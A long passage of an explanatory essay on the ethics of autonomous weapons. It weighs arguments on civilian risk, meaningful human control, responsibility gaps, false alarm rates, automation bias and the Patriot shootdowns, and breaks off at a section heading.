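In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended piloted drones on the grounds that they protect the attacker's own soldiers. His principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, applies to anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal. Other things being equal, they must choose a means that does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. On this principle, if a drone can do a justified job as well as a crewed aircraft, the army has a duty to use the drone.

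The principle of keeping soldiers out of danger applies only when their goal is good. The obligation is less compelling when their orders serve an unjust objective (The Brooklyn Rail, 2016). The principle also does not justify shifting the danger onto civilians. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO lost no one while about 500 civilians died, and the military ethicist Martin Cook remarked that the bombing would have been more precise from lower, more dangerous altitudes. A drone can fly low and slowly without risking a crew, so it can sometimes protect both soldiers and civilians.

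Strawser does not extend the principle to autonomous weapons, because he thinks the objections to them are strong enough to override it. One is the argument he later made with Purves and Jenkins that machines cannot kill for the right reasons. Erich Riesen does extend it in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He argues that commanders should also protect soldiers from guilt and psychological harm, and that an autonomous weapon would do this even if it complied with the law only as well as a piloted drone does. The gain in physical safety depends on where the pilot sits. It is small for a pilot in Nevada, who is already about as safe as a soldier can be, and larger for one who flies small drones from a cellar near the front.

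### Developing, using and having to use

Defenders of these weapons reach different conclusions. Riesen argues that states should go on developing autonomous weapons, but explicitly does not give an overall verdict in favour of using them. Simpson and Müller argue that armies may use them under regulation. They describe their two conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and mention several objections that could still make use wrong. However, a library catalogue carries a different abstract of their paper, *Just war and robots' killings*, in which the development and use of these weapons are "morally obligatory". T. X. Hammes, a defence researcher, takes a similar position in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023), arguing that democracies have a moral imperative to develop and field autonomous weapons and, if necessary, to use them.

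Development is justified if there is a reasonable chance that research will produce a weapon safer for civilians, and some way to keep it out of service until it passes its tests. Arkin can therefore consistently support both research and a moratorium. Permission to use a weapon requires evidence of how that weapon performs in a particular kind of place against a particular kind of target. Trabucco and Heller wrote in 2022 that nobody had systematically compared machines with soldiers. They proposed listing the mental tasks that each rule of war demands, then judging how well machines and people perform each task now and how much each could improve. This would identify the situations in which machines do better than people, or worse, so an army might have good grounds to use a weapon at sea but not in a town.

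An obligation to use the weapon also requires that no other available means would do as well. Arkin's comparison with precision bombs is weakest on this point. A guided bomb usually replaces an unguided one on the same target, so the comparison is fairly simple, but an autonomous drone might replace a shell, a piloted drone or no attack at all.

Defenders and critics also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. *Killer robots vs human soldiers*, in Maclean's, quotes Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, who says that a ban amounts to "preserving a minimum level of human error in targeting" and that only certainty that machines make more errors could justify it. This argument has some force against a permanent ban that covers research, but much less against a ban on use, because someone who does not know which of two weapons is safer for civilians has no evidence that the new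 one will save civilian lives.

### A soldier with the same software

Arkin mostly compares his future robot with a frightened, tired soldier under fire. The fairer comparison is with a soldier who has the robot's sensors and software, because an army that can build the robot can also give these to a person.

Several of the advantages Arkin claims for autonomous weapons also apply to remotely piloted drones. A drone pilot has no need to shoot first in self-defence. The pilot can look at the radar image, and the software can flag evidence that contradicts what the crew expects. A camera can record crimes without being attached to an autonomous weapon. The advantages particular to autonomous weapons are speed and the absence of human emotion and bias at the moment of decision. HuffPost's *Killer robot remix* argues more generally that the success of people and machines working together is not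 a reason to remove the people.

Riesen rightly compares autonomous weapons with piloted drones. Simpson and Müller's second condition supports this comparison, because it requires r2 to be as low as technology allows. If a person checking the software's proposals would prevent some wrongful deaths, an army that removes that person has not done all it could to lower r2.

However, the assisted soldier is not always available. Jamming may cut the link to a piloted drone, or an attack may leave no time for approval. The realistic alternative may then be an artillery barrage or an infantry assault, and the autonomous weapon could be safer for civilians than either. The comparison therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the weapon. An army that justifies removing the pilot because of jamming does not have that justification when the link works.

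### More strikes, more deaths

Suppose an army makes 100 piloted strikes in a month and wrongly kills 20 people, or one for every five strikes. It then buys autonomous drones that halve the rate to one for every ten. Because the drones are cheap and need no pilots, the army makes 400 strikes the next month and wrongly kills 40 people, twice as many as before despite the lower rate.

To find the change in wrongful deaths, multiply the change in the error rate by the change in the number of strikes. If the error rate halves and strikes quadruple, wrongful deaths double (½ × 4 = 2). They rise whenever strikes more than double at half the old error rate, or increase more than tenfold at a tenth of it.

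Supporters of autonomous weapons themselves expect the number of strikes to grow. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, counts among their military advantages that one soldier could do the job of many, over larger areas and around the clock. Hammes says that only autonomy would let an army use thousands of drones at once. Sparrow points out that satellite bandwidth limits how many long-range piloted drones can fly at once, a limit that would not apply to autonomous drones.

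Simpson and Müller's test accounts for this, because r2 is the risk from everything the force does, not from a single strike. The army in the example fails the test even though its new drones are twice as accurate. A regulator who licensed the weapon for its accuracy alone would not have applied the test, because trials on a range can measure a weapon's error rate but not how many drones a general will launch. Even if fewer civilians die overall, the new drones may put different people at risk. If they reach villages that piloted aircraft never attacked, those villagers are like the unlucky million under policy F.

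Defenders can reply that the extra strikes achieve something. If the army has to destroy 400 targets to win, and piloted drones would take four months and wrongly kill 80 people, then doing it in one month with 40 wrongful deaths is much better. The extra strikes might also replace shelling that would have killed more. This reply is good when the number of targets is fixed, but weaker if the enemy replaces its losses or if the army uses the extra strikes to attack lone soldiers it would once have ignored. And if both sides have autonomous drones, both may make four times as many strikes without either coming closer to winning.

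### Wars that would not otherwise happen

Making force easier to use may also lead a state to attack where it would otherwise have done nothing. Olsthoorn gives the example of targeted killing with piloted drones in Pakistan and Yemen, where critics say crewed aircraft were not an option. A drone might kill fewer civilians there than a crewed bomber would have, but without the drone there might have been no attack. If so, r1 in Simpson and Müller's terms was close to zero for those civilians, and almost no weapon could have lowered it. They call the worry that such weapons make war too likely "serious" but do not resolve it.

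Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, thinks people overstate the worry that states will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. The United States could bomb Barbados or Grenada into surrender with hardly any losses of its own, but it doesn't, so something other than the fear of casualties must restrain it. Governments that ignore the political and economic consequences of war, such as Russia's, tend to ignore their own dead as well. Body armour and field medics also reduce casualties for the side that has them, and nobody proposes to ban them. Wood also argues that some wars ought to happen. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least 500,000 civilians in about a hundred days while the United States and the United Nations stayed out. He blames their reluctance on the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before.

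Barbados shows that countries don't always go to war when force is easy to use, but that ease could still tip a close decision, as it may have done in Pakistan. The comparison with body armour works for the decision to go to war but not for what happens afterwards, since armour doesn't carry out strikes. Rwanda is morally the most powerful of Wood's examples, but it is the least suited to these weapons. The killers carried very simple weapons and moved among their victims, so software would have struggled to tell the two groups apart. Autonomous weapons might have guarded an escape corridor, but they could hardly have searched a town for murderers.

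Kyle Bogosian, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that nobody has made a clear case that total casualties would rise, though he admits he cannot show they would fall. He and Riesen also make Sparrow's point that piloted drones raise the same worry. Piloted drones do raise it, but that is a reason to worry about both, and an army that no longer needs a pilot for each drone can expand its attacks further.

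### What it costs to refuse

The last reply is that refusing a safer or more effective weapon also kills people. Hammes argues that an army without autonomous weapons could lose a major war against one that has them, with many soldiers and civilians killed. He limits this claim to major wars. He thinks it was right to refuse autonomous weapons during the long American hunts for individual suspects, when analysts had days or weeks to study each target, and says it would still be right under those conditions.

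This adds the people whom a victorious invader would kill to the count. Suppose the army with 400 strikes is defending its own country, and its use of the drones causes 20 additional wrongful deaths but prevents an occupation in which thousands would die. Refusing the drones would then be very hard to justify. The army would still have to show that the drones prevented the occupation, and that piloted ones, or fewer strikes, would not have been enough.

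It also matters who the 20 are. When an army fights on its own territory, the civilians near its strikes are often those who would suffer under occupation, so they have their own reason to accept some of the risk. Civilians in a distant country where an army hunts its enemies usually have no such reason, and on Simpson and Müller's principles the safety of the attacker's own population would not give them one.

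## The view that people must control the weapon and answer for it

A third group of writers would let a weapon attack without anyone approving each target, as long as people answer for what it does and keep meaningful human control of it, including the power to stop it where possible. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute the phrase's success with diplomats partly to "constructive ambiguity", which let governments support it without agreeing on what it required.

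Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argue in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that having a person at the trigger does not guarantee meaningful control. They describe someone who sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a bulb lights up. This person is in the loop but controls nothing that matters. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but they argue that the pilot is in control because he knows how the missile behaves and what else may be in the sky, and uses this knowledge to judge whether the shot is lawful.

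Supporters of human control disagree about its purpose. Some treat it as a way to ensure people obey the existing laws of war. Others treat it as a further requirement, so that using a weapon could comply with all those laws and still be unacceptable. Horowitz and Scharre find three worries about such a weapon in the debate. There may be nobody to answer for its mistakes. Some decisions, such as weighing civilian lives against a military gain, may be moral ones that people ought to make themselves. And a single fault could cause the weapon to attack many wrong targets.

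### Ten minutes over a square kilometre

The main accounts of control are easier to compare on one case. An officer releases a drone over a square kilometre of farmland. For ten minutes it searches for armoured vehicles, and it dives on the first match. Jamming has cut the data link, so nobody can call it back. Footage taken at launch shows two armoured vehicles in a wood and no civilians.

Horowitz and Scharre set three conditions:

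1. The people using the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about it.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to be sure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

The drone could meet all three. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, had asked for more, including "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody can stop a rock after throwing it, and that commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult. They argue that we cannot identify what is new about autonomy by using a standard that armies have almost never met.

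But a rock lands within seconds and does not choose a target on the way. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost seven kilometres in ten minutes. If cars could drive straight towards the square, the officer would have to know about the traffic across roughly 170 square kilometres to be sure that no civilian car would enter the square during a ten-minute search. For a one-minute search, the area is about five square kilometres. Being unable to recall the drone is therefore a small defect in a very short search but a serious one in a long search, and the three conditions do not make this clear.

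In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes a test in which a commander must weigh time, geography and discernment together. Ten minutes of searching over empty sea may be safer than one minute over a market, and a drone that can reliably tell a tank from a tractor can safely search for longer than one that cannot.

Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter and say people must fill three roles. The first is to act as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunction before it kills civilians. People are needed for this even if machines make fewer mistakes on average, because machines make different ones. In tests, image-recognition software has mistaken turtles for rifles, an error a person would have noticed at once. The second role is to be in a position to face criminal charges when the weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. The third is to make the decisions about life and death,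 because a machine is not a moral agent.

They think no single rule would ensure all this for every weapon. They propose a strict default, with exceptions that states would have to agree on. Each exception would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works.

| What the person does | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|
| Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
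| Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| Approves or rejects a target that software has selected | By agreed exception, for targets that people planned in advance, or for attacks on people where there are no civilians, such as the open sea |
| Watches and can stop the attack | By agreed exception, for purely defensive weapons against objects, such as guns that shoot down missiles |
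| Sets the goal before launch and does nothing more | Only if the area and time are so limited that each choice of target clearly traces back to a person |

The ten-minute drone belongs in the last row, and it probably fails. They also fail a less autonomous weapon, the British Brimstone missile, when it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator marks out. The missile cannot circle and wait, so the operator must already believe that there are targets in the box, but they conclude that the missile still makes the final choice. An early version that could work only in this way did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force asked for one that let a person select the target with a laser. By contrast, they count a salvo fired at one particular line of tanks as a human choice, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. On that reasoning,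 a drone with thirty seconds to search the wood where the two vehicles are parked might pass.

Their strict default could put civilians at greater risk. The officer could not release the drone but could still shell the wood, and a shell, unlike the drone, could not break off its attack if a tractor drove in.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask the more basic question of when a machine's action counts as a person's. They adapt a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia may fail the first condition because the phobia prevents them from responding to reasons, and someone who has been brainwashed may fail the second because the reasons they respond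 to are somebody else's.

The first condition they derive from this is "tracking". The weapon must respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that it would have acted differently if the facts had been different. They illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Its answers were good, but it had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. A low error rate in trials is therefore not proof of control. A drone could have a perfect record against armoured vehicles by recognising something else, such as churned mud, and might then attack a bulldozer.

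The second condition is "tracing". At least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must understand both, because otherwise everyone could act conscientiously without anyone being in control. For example, the drone's programmers may know that it confuses bulldozers with tanks but assume that its use is the army's business, while the officer accepts responsibility for using it but has never heard of the fault.

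Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom they cite, lists what a general would need to consider before releasing such a weapon, including its accuracy compared with weapons that people operate, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. They doubt that commanders can judge all this merely because a procedure tells them to. They conclude that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in places as disorderly as a modern battlefield, although future weapons might be.

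An attack can be under human control in this sense and still be wrong. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot operate within the laws of war, and uses it for that reason, is fully in control of it. The attack is a crime, and the commander is clearly responsible for it.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that some weapons would leave no one to blame for what they did. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine is working properly and knows that they are surrendering, but bombs them anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime.

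Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers built the machine to make its own decisions. The more its actions come from its own experience and its own "beliefs", the less they belong to the people who designed it.
- The officer ordered the mission but not the massacre. In a passage that Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes, Sparrow says that blaming officers would sometimes make them "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".
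- The machine did choose the massacre, but nobody can punish a machine, so he thinks that nobody can hold it responsible either.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. He says enemies owe each other at least that much respect, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed their son and why. If courts could not identify those responsible for war crimes, the laws of war would also lose much of their force. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

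Unlike any drone described so far, the aircraft in Sparrow's example has something like desires and might even bomb prisoners out of revenge. He says that weapons which merely act without immediate human control raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His argument therefore has little bearing on a drone that compares images with a fixed profile for ten minutes. It applies better to weapons that learn from experience, whose behaviour soon becomes hard to predict.

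### Commanders already answer for what they cannot predict

A gunner cannot say exactly where each shell will land, and a general cannot foresee everything a frightened platoon will do, but both still answer for their orders. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already settles who is responsible for what, and can do so for robots. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues that an officer who releases an unpredictable weapon knows it may do something unforeseen and chooses to expose people to that risk, and so is reckless if the risk is unreasonable.

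This seems to answer most of Sparrow's case. If a weapon is so erratic that nobody could have foreseen the massacre, an officer who knew it was erratic had a strong reason not to launch it. The weapon's unpredictability makes the officer less to blame for the particular deaths but more to blame for the launch. A careful officer with a well-tested weapon may still face a freak error for which nobody deserves blame, but Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in every war. He objects to weapons with which it is *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible.

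The remaining problem is partly legal. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, holds that commanders control an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would follow from their order and would not occur without it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders can rely on this only if they are confident that the battlefield resembles their picture of it. That confidence is seldom justified in a crowded town. When the weapon kills civilians, the commander can plead ignorance, and the manufacturer and programmers can say that nobody could have tested it against every situation. A conviction for a war crime requires proof of intent or knowledge, so a court might convict none of them. An officer can therefore be morally to blame for recklessness without being guilty of a war crime.

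Leveringhaus adds that states can pay compensation when individuals cannot be blamed. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage, although no commander had ordered it. Bales himself went to prison. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that compensation serves a different purpose from a trial, which condemns the act and punishes the person who committed it. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) looks instead to collective responsibility, and would still prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop but allow some with a human on the loop.

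### "My decision and my responsibility"

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos (2026) writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

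Nothing in this account suggests that he was careless, since every report he had agreed. He took responsibility anyway, which is different from confessing to a crime, and did not blame the snipers he had relied on. He could tell the wounded men, his commander and himself what he had known, why he had believed it and where it had gone wrong. Sparrow thinks relatives are owed this kind of answer.

The officer with the ten-minute drone could give part of that answer by explaining why she chose that square, profile and length of time. If the drone hit a bulldozer, she could not explain why unless she knew how its software recognised targets, or an engineer could tell her. Anyone can say "my responsibility" without knowing what happened, so the words mean much less from someone who cannot explain it.

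Ramos argues that removing people from the decision would be a mistake in close combat on the ground, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story is weak evidence that human judgement prevents mistakes, because a person approved the attack he describes and it still hit the wrong men. He also says that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome.

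### Blame without control

A rule that someone must always answer for the weapon can also produce a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and this protects the system.

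A soldier supervising twenty drones could easily end up in this position. If each drone finds one target during a ten-minute search, the soldier has an average of thirty seconds to assess each attack, and several drones may dive at once. He is on the loop, with a button that stops the attack, and an investigation could establish that he did not press it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, makes him less likely to press it. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervising ever faster weapons may leave only an illusion of control.

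Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose to close Sparrow's responsibility gap by having someone agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of a high office. This might suit a general who can refuse both the office and the weapon, but it would be unfair to a conscript at a screen, who can refuse neither. Even with a general, it guarantees only that someone will take the blame. A volunteer who cannot influence the weapon does not make it safer.

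Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that blaming people who lacked the relevant kind of control is unfair, and that courts may find such blame hard to enforce. They suggest a better way to assign responsibility, using the example of an airline pilot. Before taking off, a pilot should check that the aircraft will let him do what he may have to do, or have others check it for him. If he skips the check, he may be responsible for a later accident even if he could no longer prevent it. But if the designers made the fault impossible to find, responsibility moves back to them. In the same way, the supervisor of twenty drones should answer for ignoring a clear warning that he had time to read, while the officer who assigned him that many should answer for the ones the supervisor never had time to look at.

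This view requires armies to decide who answers for what before an attack, and to give those people the power to refuse. Otherwise, investigators will tend to blame whoever was most directly involved in firing the weapon.

### "Appropriate" judgment or binding rules

US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not meaningful human control. An officer can exercise judgment before launch and have no influence over the weapon afterwards, so the ten-minute drone could comply. But Horowitz and Scharre list substantial safeguards in the 2012 version, including realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, time limits on operation, protection against tampering, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These safeguards meet much of Horowitz and Scharre's own third condition.

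American diplomats have argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree, since a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would keep a ship's gun from stopping a missile in time. But they disagree with the diplomats about who may grant exceptions. Under the American approach, the Pentagon decides what level of judgment is appropriate. Its 2012 directive barred supervised autonomous weapons from selecting people as targets but let senior officials override that restriction. So a weapon that fails a national review one year can pass the next if the policy changes, and another country's review may use different criteria.

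Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that states should "negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control" over the selection and attack of targets. The Red Cross later proposed banning some autonomous weapons and setting limits on the rest, including human supervision and the power to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer their own default because it would also cover weapons that nobody foresaw when writing the treaty. Binding rules would make the exceptions harder to change. That would be an advantage if armies were tempted to relax them in wartime, but a drawback if a later weapon proved safer than the treaty's drafters expected.

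### What states agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement adds two years to talks that began in 2014 and does not commit states to making the rules legally binding.

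Many had wanted a stronger result. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about a hundred countries supported binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

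A nonbinding text could still be useful if it specified how long and how widely a weapon may search, because armies could train to that standard and critics could judge them by it. But each government would still decide its own exceptions, much as the Pentagon does now. A binding text would need consensus under the convention, and ABC News notes that any single country can block an agreement. The states that want a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, though the United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty.

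## How often machines and people attack the wrong target

The length of time and the area over which a weapon can safely search depend on how often it attacks the wrong target. No army is known to have published that figure for an autonomous weapon in combat. The available evidence comes from laboratory tests, investigations of a few disasters, and incomplete records of people's mistakes.

### Kinds of error

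A drone looking for tanks misses a target if it flies over one without reacting. The tank may go on to kill people, but the drone has not attacked the wrong target. If the drone dives on a tractor, that is a false alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of people and objects other than lawful targets that the software classes as targets. If a drone passes a hundred tractors, cars and barns and classes two of them as tanks, its false alarm rate is 2%.

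An army can reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. Raising the score that an object must reach before the drone dives spares more tractors but lets more tanks escape. A commander who is losing has a strong reason to lower the required score, so a false alarm rate measured in peacetime trials applies only while the setting stays the same.

A drone can also recognise a tank correctly and still be wrong to attack it, for example if the crew has just climbed out with their hands up or an ambulance is driving past. Trials that score software on labelled photographs will count this attack as a success, since the object was a tank.

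Finally, many weapons can share one fault. Suppose a hundred soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of firing at the wrong target on a given day. On average, one soldier a day will do so, and more than five will on fewer than one day in a thousand. Now suppose a hundred drones run the same software, and each day there is a 1% chance that conditions trigger a fault that sends all of them to the wrong targets. The average is still one wrongful attack a day, but all hundred happen together, on about one day in a hundred. Real soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent, because panic spreads and a false report can mislead a whole platoon. But those mistakes usually stay within one platoon, while a software fault can affect drones along an entire front at once.

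### Unfamiliar places and deceptive enemies

Engineers train recognition software on thousands of labelled images. The software adjusts itself until it gives the right labels, using whatever features of the images work. Like the software that recognised snow instead of wolves, it can then score very well on new pictures from the same collection but badly on pictures from a place that looks different.

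*ObjectNet* (Barbu and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect using photographs of ordinary household objects in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its back, and in unexpected rooms. The best recognition programs of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on the standard test. Later programs have closed much of that gap, but they are often too large for the cheap computer on a small drone. War also keeps changing what targets look like. Crews in Ukraine have welded so much sheet metal and netting onto their tanks that some look more like sheds.

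An enemy will look for these weaknesses. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which American engineers spent days training a robot's software to detect marines who walked around it. They then asked eight marines to reach the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed the pair under the box, but the software had only learned to recognise people walking.

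Those marines caused missed targets, but an enemy, or a third party who wants to provoke outrage, could also cause false alarms. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the turtle that software mistook for a rifle, a plastic model that researchers had printed with a pattern designed to cause that error. Someone who understood a drone's software might paint a similar pattern on a bus to make the drone mistake it for a target. People fall for tricks too, as NATO pilots did when they bombed dummy tanks during the Kosovo war. But pilots who hear about the dummies can look more carefully on the next flight, while a drone needs new software to avoid repeating the mistake.

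### Ten thousand people, a hundred combatants

Even good software can attack mostly the wrong people when few of those present are combatants. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in an area are combatants, and a weapon marks 95% of the combatants and 2% of everyone else. It will mark 95 combatants and 198 other people, so only 32% of the 293 people it marks are combatants.

If the same weapon searches an area where half of the 10,000 people are combatants, it marks 4,750 of them and 100 others. Now 98% of those it marks are combatants, although the software is exactly the same. In general, if a share *p* of the people are combatants, the weapon detects a share *d* of combatants, and its false alarm rate is *f*, then the share of marked people who are combatants is

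*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When combatants are rare, the second term in the bracket dominates. To reach 95% in the first area, the weapon could wrongly mark only five of the 9,900 others, a false alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one-fortieth of the earlier rate.

An army could add a reviewer who must approve each attack. Suppose he wrongly rejects 10% of the real combatants, which leaves 85 or 86 of the original 95. How often the army attacks the wrong target then depends heavily on how many false alarms he catches.

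| Area and reviewer | Combatants attacked | Others attacked | Combatants as a share of those attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% combatants, no reviewer | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 50% combatants, no reviewer | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1% combatants, reviewer catches 80% of false alarms | about 86 | about 40 | 68% |
| 1% combatants, reviewer catches 20% of false alarms | about 86 | about 158 | 35% |

The careful reviewer saves 158 people and the careless one saves 40, but both would satisfy a rule that only required human approval.

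The last column can mislead, however. In the first two rows, a person who is not a combatant faces the same 2% risk of being marked. An army could truthfully report a 98% success rate from the second area, but readers would learn almost nothing from that figure about how dangerous the weapon is to a civilian. Simpson and Müller's test concerns that civilian's risk, so the false alarm rate matters more for it than the share of the dead who were fighters.

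The example also assumes that the weapon scans each person once. If it circled and scanned everyone ten times, and each scan were independent, the chance of wrongly marking a given civilian at least once would rise from 2% to about 18%, and some 1,800 people would be wrongly marked. Real scans are not independent, because a shovel that resembles a rifle in one frame will usually resemble one in the next, so the true figure would lie between the two. Repeated scans still add to the risk, which is another reason to limit how long a weapon may search.

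### Whether the reviewer really checks

Several experiments suggest that people can easily become careless when they review a machine's decisions. In automation bias, people either overlook a problem because the machine did not report it or do something wrong by following the machine's recommendation.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students performed a simulated flying task in which they watched a set of gauges. Some of them had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users missed the event 41% of the time, while students without the aid missed the same events 3% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it in about 65% of cases, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always correct.

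A more recent study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), came closer to a real decision to kill. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the damage that a drone strike does. Participants then saw a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians, and had to say which one a particular picture had been and whether to fire a missile at it. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time, little better than chance.

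Neither experiment used soldiers who had trained for months with one system. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how experience affects automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or from an AI system, described as either well tested or still under development, and could change their answer.

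People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the system's competence also mattered. If soldiers behave in the same way, a short introductory course could make conscripts worse at reviewing the system's advice than no course would. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures in safety, so the overall pattern is more informative for armies than the exact size of the effect.

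These findings are a reason not to assume the 80% figure for the reviewer in the worked example, but they don't establish the 20% figure either. An army can help reviewers catch more mistakes by giving them enough time and a separate source of information, since a reviewer who sees only the image that misled the software will often be misled too. It could also add known false alarms to the queue and measure how many the reviewer catches, much as airports test their baggage screeners.

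### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American missile system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles, either with a crew member approving each launch or automatically under a crew's supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait fired on a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. A Patriot radar then locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot responded by firing a missile at the radar. On 2 April, another Patriot missile hit a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

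In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for that class were too broad, because they had to cover many different missiles. The aircraft's system for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working. The battery had no link to the wider network, so its crew lacked other information about what was in the sky. They had about a minute to decide, and they approved the launch.

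In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles, because the Patriot had engaged all nine that Iraq fired at targets it was defending. But the board also found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That training made sense for a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to question it. In this war, though, Iraqi aircraft hardly flew, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything the radars detected was friendly.

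This is the worked example with aircraft instead of people. Two losses in 41,000 flights is a tiny rate, which a manufacturer could honestly call excellent, but on these figures two of the eleven things the Patriot engaged were friendly. The board noted that with perhaps millions of encounters between Patriot radars and friendly aircraft, even a very unlikely failure would sometimes happen. Having a human in the loop did not save the Tornado's crew, partly because the operators' only information about the aircraft came from the system that had misidentified it.

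### What the drone chose in Zaporizhzhia

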